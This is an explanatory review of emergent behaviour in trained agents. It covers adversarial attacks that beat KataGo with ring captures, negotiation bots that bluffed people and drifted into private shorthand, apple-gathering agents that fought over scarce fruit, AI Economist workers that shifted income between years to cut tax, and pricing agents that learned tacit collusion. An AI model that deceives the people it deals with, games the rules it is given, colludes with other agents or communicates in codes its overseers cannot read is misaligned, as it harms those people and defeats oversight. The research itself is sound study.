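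A person can tell whether a group is in danger by counting its liberties. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and a count for a large group has to build up from stone to stone. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested the network learned a local way of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large ring-shaped groups. Double counting is one possible cause. Information about a liberty passes each stone once along a line, but in a ring it can come round again, so that two liberties look like four or six and a dying group looks safe.

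Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the ring itself affects KataGo's evaluation. They took positions with a complete ring and changed the colour of one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. This barely changed the score, which groups were alive or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The evidence does not establish that the network double counts liberties.

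In a typical game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Pelrine's team analysed one game move by move. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring with a reply that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that, the game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

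More search helps KataGo because it can detect the capture before it happens. In ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the fully trained adversary sets up its captures further in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion.

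### Looking for a weakness

The two adversary teams were looking for failures, whereas Baker and colleagues were training agents to play hide-and-seek when box surfing appeared. Wang and colleagues write that they knew KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. That some winning strategy existed was therefore no surprise, but nobody had specified passing tricks or rings in the adversary's reward, and the researchers describe KataGo's failures as surprising and quite unlike human mistakes. Gleave and colleagues also call it surprising that kneeling worked so well and that a player could do better when blinded.

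By this report's test, the researchers expected to find some attack but did not anticipate the form each one took. The evidence that they were surprised again comes from remarks in papers written after the results. There is also some indirect evidence for KataGo, since enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019 and, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

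### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

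Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had been running for longer and with more positions. For the second, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against each new adversary and then a new adversary against KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. Each defence failed against a newly trained adversary.

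| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
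| Vision transformer | ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one that doesn't use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary take two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a dead group comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

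The different rings pose much the same problem to a human, but KataGo's training on one kind carried over poorly to the next. The training did make attacks harder, and the long-ring adversary in the table won just 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. Learning to resist a known attack also takes relatively little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how well later ones would do.

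The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by Ju, Wu and colleagues, complicates both conclusions. They trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. When games began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time, so the design of the network evidently matters. However, these figures come from 24 set openings, and nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, which is how researchers defeated the other defences.

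The convolutional network's failure also suggests that training methods other than self-play can leave this gap. Large rings of this kind are rare in normal games, so a network trained on strong human play will also have few examples to learn from.

### What self-play leaves out

Training improves a player's average performance over the positions it meets. Written as a sum over positions s, the average error is

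E = Σ d(s) · e(s)

where e(s) is the error in position s and d(s) is how often that position occurs. In self-play, d depends on the habits of the player and its copies. Suppose a dangerous ring arises in one game in 10,000. Even if the player always misjudges it, correcting the mistake can change the result of at most one game in 10,000, so training will hardly register the improvement. An adversary does not need to increase e anywhere. It changes d, by steering nearly every game towards a position where the error is already large.

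An agent trained by self-play can beat copies of itself and still lose to an unfamiliar opponent. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and an equilibrium strategy has no weakness for an opponent to exploit. In practice, the agent plays a limited number of games, and its network must generalise from them. It can end up in a local equilibrium, where no small change to its policy helps against the opponents it meets, but a very different opponent would beat it easily. Adversaries that start from random play are useful for finding such cases because they begin by playing very differently from the agent they attack.

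Researchers can measure the gap in smaller games such as Chomp, where a computer can work out the winning moves exactly. Two players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained a Go-style self-play program on Chomp. In the recorded games on square boards, the program found the right move on every turn where it could force a win. It matched the exact solution only 60.9% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47.4% on a 10 × 11 board. Its play became reliable only near the end, when little of the board was left. That fits the coverage explanation, since many different games pass through the same small final positions. The lack of any reward before the end of the game may also contribute.

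More self-play can make an agent harder to exploit if the game is small enough. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent on a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and trained separate opponents to exploit frozen copies of it from different points in its training. Winning every round through a successful bid would earn an opponent 2 units per round. The opponents earned about 1 unit per round against an early copy and less against later copies. They used a standard learning method, so a better attacker might still exploit the agent more.

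One remedy for larger games is to train agents against a wider range of opponents. League training keeps a pool of rivals, some of which specialise in finding weaknesses. A related method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly adds a new policy trained to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried both on the video game Street Fighter. Agents trained with these methods were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but attackers, including human players, could still find weaknesses in them.

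## Bluffing, overuse of shared resources and tax avoidance in simulated societies

Hide-and-seek, wrestling and Go are contests in which one side gains what the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players can also gain together, for example by closing a deal or by leaving enough of a shared resource for it to grow back. Research teams at Facebook, DeepMind and the software company Salesforce trained agents in such games and saw them bluff, deplete a shared resource and avoid taxes. The researchers had good reasons to expect much of this behavior, more than the hide-and-seek team had to expect box surfing, although the press made the Facebook experiment famous as a case of machines out of control.

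### Bluffing over books and hats

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to haggle in English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. Each player has its own private values for the items, and the values of all the items add up to 10. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both get everything they want. They exchange messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters what it thinks they agreed. A player's reward is the value of the items it gets. Both get 0 if their entries differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

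The team first collected 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers and trained a neural network to imitate them. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then tried two ways of making it pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent held about 4,000 practice negotiations with a fixed copy of the imitation model. The other involved no further training. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score:

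R(u) = average of r · p over the simulated endings of message u

Here r is the number of points the agent would get from the deal it expects at the end of the simulated conversation, and p is the probability the network assigns to that deal. The factor p matters because both sides get nothing if there is a misunderstanding.

The best-known result is a bluff. In one negotiation with a person, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, while four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. The agent first offered the ball in return for the hats and books, and the person refused. The agent then appeared to concede by giving up the books and asking only for the hats. It scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

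Bluffing was an emergent strategy, since no part of the reward was for bluffing and Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal?*, states that the behaviour "was not programmed by the researchers". It is less clear that it was unanticipated. In explaining why they simulate endings, Lewis and colleagues point out that the imitation model would assign a low probability to a deceptive message, because people in the data were mostly honest, but that such a message might still earn a high reward. This is close to a prediction, though they published it together with the result.

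Lewis and colleagues also don't say how often the agents bluffed, reporting only "numerous cases". A rate would help, since people who haggle often open by asking for too much, and an agent that has picked up this habit from human conversations will sometimes ask for things it doesn't value. The paper compares the behaviour to lying in children, which requires a guess about what somebody else believes, but the agent only has to predict that conversations in which it first asks for the books tend to end with it getting the hats.

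The scores show what the tougher tactics were worth. The agent's average comes first in each pair, and failed negotiations count as 0.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Simulated endings | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
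| Both methods | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

With both methods, the agent outscored its human partners, but its average of 4.6 points was no better than the 4.7 achieved by plain imitation. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but many people preferred no deal, and no points, to giving in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. The agent had practised with the imitation model, which was much more likely to give in. The wrestlers in the previous section had a similar problem when they trained against a single opponent.

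The agents also picked up an unwanted habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human conversations, messages that began this way usually came at the end, so the agents had apparently learned that such messages help to close a deal.

### The secret language that Facebook did not shut down

The reward did not require the agents to write English, and when Lewis and colleagues let both sides learn, the messages drifted away from human language. They therefore kept one side fixed and trained the other, following every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on human conversations. In the exchange that newspapers later reprinted, one bot wrote "i i can i i i everything else". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates this as "I'll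 have three, and you have everything else."

Two agents that change together can still understand each other as their grammar gets worse, and this game didn't deduct points for bad grammar. That is enough to explain the drift into shorthand, though the shorthand may also be an efficient way for two bots to negotiate, as Kahn describes it.

Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the bots' English intelligible, and the research went on. Many newspapers falsely reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had frightened the researchers. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". According to the timeline in Sneha's *How the Story of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Newslaundry, 2017), Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017, the paper followed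 on 16 June, and the article that set off the wider coverage appeared on 14 July. The paper already describes the fixed partner and gives the drift away from intelligible English as the reason for it. Sneha also reported, on 3 August, that a post by Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that the team had reprogrammed the bots to use only English.

The story resurfaced in February 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels. Batra told Kahn that people were again reading intentions into something with a mechanical explanation, though the mechanism was probably different this time. The Facebook bots' language drifted because training rewarded whatever led to a good deal. The Moltbook bots were language models that had finished training and were producing text like their training data, which, as Batra noted, no doubt included coverage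 of the 2017 experiment. At least two of the most viral screenshots also traced back to people marketing messaging apps.

The effect is real and has also appeared outside Facebook. Kahn cites work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI, also from 2017, in which agents that had to coordinate on tasks developed a simple language of their own. Kahn expects that agents that keep learning while working together could develop codes that people would struggle to monitor.

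### Scarce apples and aggression

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) started from a theory and built games to study it. A player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates or defects in a single move, but people in real conflicts have to work out how to do either over many steps, and one may be harder to learn than the other.

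The paper uses four payoffs to define a social dilemma. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The last two conditions each give a player a reason to defect. Under greed (T > R), exploiting a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation. Under fear (P > S), being the only cooperator is worse than mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma contains both.

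In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each apple is worth 1 point and reappears after a set delay. The agents can also fire beams at each other, and one that is hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, so its only use is to let an agent collect apples alone while the other is out. The agents learned by a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

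Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the rate at which agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were slow to return or where a hit removed the opponent for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. If apples come back faster than one agent can pick them up, it gains nothing by removing the other. When apples are scarce, an agent presumably also gives up less by firing, because it has little else to do while it waits, so the firing rate doesn't measure greed alone.

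In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, each wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The average number of wolves present at a capture rose with the bonus for hunting together and with the set distance. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To check that these games were social dilemmas, the researchers treated agents trained in peaceful settings as cooperators and those trained in harsh settings as defectors, had them play one another, and entered the average scores in a payoff table. When Gathering was a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

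These results were anticipated. Leibo and colleagues wanted to test whether conflict would emerge where apples were scarce, and they describe the Wolfpack result as what they expected. The effect of network size is more informative, because a payoff table can't predict it. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that the harder skill in each game needs a larger network. Hitting a moving opponent is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. Making agents more capable can therefore increase conflict in one game and reduce it in another, even when both games have prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

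### A commons that the learners emptied

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which apples grow back differently than in the Gathering paper. The chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples are left within two squares.

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
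|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1% |
| 3–4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

An apple regrows in ten steps on average if five apples are nearby, and in a hundred if only one is. A patch with no apples stays empty until the game ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent's reward is the number of apples it collects. Agents can also fire a time-out beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

In theory, self-interested agents should take too many apples, because the agent that takes an apple gets the whole benefit while everyone shares the loss of future growth. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. An agent alone on a map bears the whole loss, so it should hold back, and a single agent did learn to harvest sustainably.

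With several agents, training went through three phases. For about 900 games the agents got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, which gave them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500 the harvest recovered. Agents had learned to remove rivals and take their share when apples were scarce, and over time they did this even when apples were less scarce. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

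The beam saved the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting at any moment. When the researchers disabled it, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game. The researchers hadn't built this solution into the model, and the paper raises the new possibility that trial and error is enough to preserve a shared resource without negotiation. But peace, which the paper measures as the average number of agents not in time-out, fell steadily while the harvest recovered. After 3,000 games, an agent did better by firing, regardless of what the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group would have done best with seven agents that did not fire.

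Perolat and colleagues also looked for exclusion, in which an agent keeps others away from part of the map. They first had to make this easier by letting only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent took over a territory, drove the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest. In later runs, all twelve could fire, and walls divided the map into regions. If each region had a single entrance, rewards became very unequal because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples. Its lead lasted only if one region was richer than the others; otherwise, the other agents caught up. With more entrances or no walls, the inequality disappeared.

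The researchers had reasons to look for territories, since lobster fishers and volunteers in a similar laboratory game had already divided their resources into them. Depletion and exclusion were therefore both anticipated, at least in general terms. The way the harvest recovered is a better candidate for a surprise, but Perolat and colleagues say only that they did not assume it, not that they expected something else.

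The agents kept getting better at harvesting apples throughout the collapse in their rewards. Perolat and colleagues could tell because, besides reward, they recorded equality, peace and sustainability (the average time in the game at which agents collect apples). A researcher who looked only at rewards would have seen them rise, collapse and recover, and might have blamed unstable training.

Researchers still use this type of game. *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite for evaluating learning agents in sequential social dilemmas. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) builds on both DeepMind studies and addresses cooperation when rewards change.

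### Moving income between tax years

Unlike the commons game, whose rules were fixed, the simulation in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) includes an agent, the planner, that sets some of the rules. Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. Building a house takes one unit of each material and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. A game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

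A worker's reward at each step is the change in its utility u. In the revised version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, define it as

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23,

where C is the number of coins the worker holds and L the labour it has done so far. Each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before. In one set of experiments, the planner's reward depended on the sum of all incomes multiplied by a measure of equality. The planner couldn't observe the workers' skills and had no knowledge of economic theory. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022.

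Some results followed economic intuition. Workers with little building skill gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled worker bought materials and built houses. High-income workers also learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which lowered their tax. The researchers measured the saving by comparing the tax a worker paid over ten years with what it would have owed if it had earned its average income every year.

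Whether alternating between high and low incomes reduces a worker's total tax depends on the tax schedule. For example, a worker who will earn 200 coins over two years could earn 100 in each year or all 200 in one. A progressive tax charges a higher rate on higher slices of income.

| Tax rates | 100 + 100 | 200 + 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive: 10% on the first 100 coins, 30% above | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
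| Regressive: 30% on the first 100 coins, 10% above | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 10 = 40 |

With the progressive tax, bunching the income doubles the bill, because half of it moves into the expensive bracket. With the regressive tax, bunching saves 20 coins. In general, if T(z) is the tax on income z and the rates rise with income, then

T(z₁) + T(z₂) ≥ 2 · T((z₁ + z₂) / 2),

so an even income never costs more. If the rates fall with income, the inequality turns round.

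The experiments match this arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues tested several tax schedules, including a copy of the 2018 US federal income tax, which is progressive. Under that schedule, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays a total of about 36 coins in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays about 45. The workers did not game this tax, but they did game the schedules that the planner learned and those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which in this economy mostly gave lower rates at higher incomes.

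In the 2021 version, the planner set its highest rates on income between about 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates on the brackets on either side, so the schedule was neither progressive nor regressive throughout. This also rewards uneven incomes, because a worker who earns a lot one year and little the next pays the high rate in only one of the two years. If the rates were 10% up to 40 coins, 50% from 40 to 160 and 10% above that, a worker who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 128 in tax, while one who earned 280 and then 40 would pay 80.

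The rest of the simulation's design made this tax avoidance easy. Workers could see the current rates and how much of the tax year was left. Taxable income was the change in a worker's coins since the start of the year, so a builder could lower it by buying materials late in one year and building the houses in the next. A low-income year did no harm in itself, because workers never had to spend coins on food or rent. The simulation divided the revenue equally among four workers, so when one worker avoided 20 coins of tax, everyone's share fell by 5 and that worker still gained 15 overall.

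Zheng and colleagues rightly call the tax gaming emergent, since they rewarded only utility, but they don't say that it surprised them. In the 2021 version, they list strategic responses by taxpayers among the known problems of high tax rates, and they present the gaming as evidence that their simulation is realistic. They also argue that deriving such strategies from theory would be "prohibitively complex" in an economy like this one. That may be true of the full behaviour, which includes trading and building, but anyone who had seen the tax schedule could have predicted the direction of the gaming with simple arithmetic. Nobody could have seen the schedule beforehand, though, because the planner was still learning it.

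The planner did well despite the gaming. In the 2020 version, its schedule beat the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the formula, which depends on how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. The researchers had estimated this elasticity by regression, the usual method, which in the 2021 version gives about 0.87. When they tried many values, the formula worked best at about 3, in large part because the workers' incomes depend on one another. If the tax on high incomes rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earn less even though the higher rate never applies to them. When the formula used the best elasticity for each setting, the planner's lead was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the stronger baseline may not account for the whole drop.

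This reward gives the planner no particular incentive to stop tax gaming. The planner could have stopped it by choosing steadily rising rates, but it received a higher overall reward from a schedule that allowed some avoidance. If the designers had wanted workers to pay tax on a steady income, they would have needed to include that in the planner's reward.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the 2020 simulation with people, who earned real money according to their results. They switched off trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and scaled down the tax brackets, because people built fewer houses. One of the planner's tax schedules did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. Unlike the trained workers, people blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and some trapped others in corners, much as the hiders had done to the seekers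 in the food-guarding game. The researchers attributed this partly to the lack of trade, since a worker that can sell to the others has less reason to shut them out.

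## Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Two sellers of similar products face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication, because each expects the other to punish a price cut.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by trial and error. They let Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market and rewarded each agent only for its own profit. The agents ended up with prices well above the competitive level and usually responded to a price cut with a short price war. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), their market has become the standard benchmark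 for research on algorithmic collusion.

### A market with two sellers

Each seller offers one product. In every period, both choose a price at the same moment, and customers then buy one of the two products or nothing. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 follows a formula known as logit demand:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products, and the 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. The number μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. If μ is close to 0, nearly everyone buys the cheaper one. In the baseline market, a is 2, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs the seller 1, so a seller's profit is (p − 1) × q.

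If both sellers charge 1.473, each exponential is about 8.23, and each seller gets 8.23 / 17.46, or 47.1% of the customers. Each seller's profit is then 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. The table compares this with two other situations.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single period | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
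| One undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92. If one seller keeps its price at 1.92, the other earns the most in the short run by charging 1.66.

Whether undercutting pays in the long run depends on what happens next. Suppose a price cut sets off a lasting price war, in which both sellers charge the Nash price for good. If δ is the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, the high price holds as long as

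0.3375 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229 / (1 − δ),

which gives

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.4, far below their baseline δ of 0.95. At that baseline, a seller that keeps to the monopoly price would earn a total discounted profit of 6.75, while one that undercuts would earn 4.65. A high price is therefore easy to sustain in theory, but the agents have to discover both the price and the threat that deters undercutting.

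### Learning prices from a table

The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, and 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Their memory covers only what both sellers charged in the previous period. Each agent's table has an entry for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 (15 × 15) possible situations, or 3,375 entries in total. The agents are given no information about demand or costs. Their tables start with the values that would be correct if the rival always picked its price at random.

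After each period, an agent corrects one entry by the Q-learning rule from the first section, with its profit as the reward and δ in place of γ. Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period and one now cuts to 1.62 while the other stays at 1.78. The cut earns 0.354, compared with 0.322 for staying. Suppose the agent's entry for this cut is 6.40, but its best entry for the new situation is only 6.10 because the rival tends to respond with a low price. With α at 0.15, the target is 0.354 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.149, and the entry becomes 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.149 = 6.36. The estimated value of cutting has fallen, even though the cut earned more that period. An agent can learn to avoid undercutting this way without representing its rival's intentions.

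To fill the table, the agents have to experiment. In period t, an agent picks a random price with probability

ε = e^(−βt)

and otherwise the price with the highest entry. For their most detailed analysis, Calvano and colleagues set β to 0.000004. An agent then chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and less than 2% after a million. They treated a session as finished once neither agent's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods. No theorem guarantees that this will ever happen, but nearly all sessions got there.

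### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 if the sellers do as well as a monopolist. An average profit of 0.320, for example, gives (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85.

The simulations covered every combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β, the two learning parameters, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the grid, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of parameters. With α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004, it was 85%.

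Prices were further from the monopoly level than a profit gain of 85% suggests. When both agents settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78, two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. That price still yields about 87% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring, because profit changes very little near the monopoly price.

The two agents kept prices up in many different ways. They charged the same constant price in only 28% of the sessions. In another 37%, their prices were constant but different, and in the rest, their prices cycled, mostly between two pairs of prices.

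High profits could also mean that the agents had overlooked a profitable price cut. To check, Calvano and colleagues froze each agent's final policy and calculated the best reply to it. In half of the sessions, both agents were playing a best reply at the prices they had settled on, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. On average, an agent gave up only 0.2% of the profit it could have earned. The policies were further from best replies in situations that no longer arose, and the two agents almost never both had a best reply for all 225 possible situations.

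### Forcing a price cut

The paper's best-known test measures how the agents respond when one undercuts the other. After a session had converged, the researchers forced one agent to spend a single period charging the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both agents then went back to following their learned policies.

The other agent cut its price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, it cut by about 13%, to around 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The agent that had made the forced cut didn't return to 1.78 either, but charged slightly more than its rival on average. Prices then climbed back, and the price war usually ended after five to seven periods.

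A short price war is enough to deter price cuts because a cut gains little. Starting from 1.78, the most profitable cut earns a seller an extra 0.031 in one period. If both sellers then charge 1.54, each earns 0.252 instead of 0.322, so one such period costs a seller 0.071, more than twice the gain. Calvano and colleagues found that a cut lowered the agent's discounted profits by 3–4% on average. Cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases when both agents had settled on the same price, and in 93.6% over all sessions, according to the paper's online appendix.

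When the forced agent lowered its price only a little, both agents went well below that price in the next period before coming back up. Agents whose prices were merely drifting back to their usual level would have had no reason to go down first. Across the grid, harsher price cuts by the rival were correlated with higher profit gains, with a coefficient of 0.76.

None of the agents learned to answer a price cut with a permanent price war, the strategy that textbooks use and that I used above to calculate the threshold. Exploration is the likely reason. While learning, each agent sometimes picks a low price at random, so a pair that punished price cuts permanently would soon be stuck at low prices. Policies that restart cooperation let prices recover from these random cuts. In 92% of sessions, the two agents returned to their long-run prices from all 225 situations.

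The pattern is easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), after one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices later recovered. In all but one of the pairs, however, at least one agent could still have gained by changing its policy. Economists dispute whether the threat of punishment keeps the prices up.

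### Agents without memory or foresight

If the agents sustain high prices by punishing cuts, prices should fall when the agents can't punish or have no reason to fear punishment. An agent that can't remember the last period's prices doesn't know that its rival has undercut it, so it can't punish the cut. An agent with a δ of 0 ignores the price war that will follow its own cut.

In sessions without memory, the average profit gain was 18.5%. Part of that comes from the list of available prices, because the Nash price lies between two of them and the profit gain is already 12% if both sellers charge the one just above it. The researchers also set δ to 0 in these sessions, reasoning that an agent without memory can't influence the future.

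When the agents kept their memory and the researchers lowered δ, the profit gain fell smoothly from 85% to 16% at a δ of 0.35, starting well before δ reached the threshold of 0.39. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also changes how quickly new experience replaces old, which interferes with learning.

In these controls, the same kind of agent learned to price almost competitively, which rules out the simplest objection, that Q-learning always produces high prices. These results are harder to reconcile with an older experiment.

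### Collusion without memory

Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, had found collusion among Q-learning agents more than a decade earlier, even when the agents had no memory. Their firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises:

price = 40 − total production, with a cost of 4 per unit.

Two firms produce a total of 24 units in the Nash equilibrium and share a profit of 288. If they cut production to 18, they would share 324. Waltman and Kaymak let two to six firms play for a million periods and repeated each setting 100 times, with α always at 0.5. The table converts the average joint profits into profit gains. The same averages appear in Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (2011).

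| Firms | Without memory | With memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 81% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 64% |
| 6 | 83% | 79% |

With three or more firms, those without memory did better than those with it, even though they couldn't punish rivals. Waltman and Kaymak call collusion without memory "quite a remarkable result" and prove that it occurs in a simple case with two firms and two production levels.

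Suppose each firm can produce 10 or 12 units. Each earns 160 if both produce 10, and 144 if both produce 12. If they differ, the firm producing 12 earns 168 and the other earns 140. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm earns more by producing 12 whatever the other does. One firm experimenting is enough to move both from low to high production, but moving back requires both to experiment in the same period, which looks much less likely.

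But in this experiment the chance of trying the worse-looking option depends on how much worse it looks. With two options, it is

1 / (1 + e^(gap/T)),

where gap is the difference between the two table entries and T is a number that shrinks during training. When both firms produce 10, the gap is about 160 − 144 = 16. When both produce 12, it is usually no more than 144 − 140 = 4. If T is 2, one of the firms leaves low production about once in 1,500 periods, while both try it together about once in 70. As T approaches zero, the firms spend nearly all their time at low production, provided that recent experience carries enough weight. Waltman and Kaymak report that if the chance of experimenting is fixed instead, firms typically spend most of their time in the Nash equilibrium.

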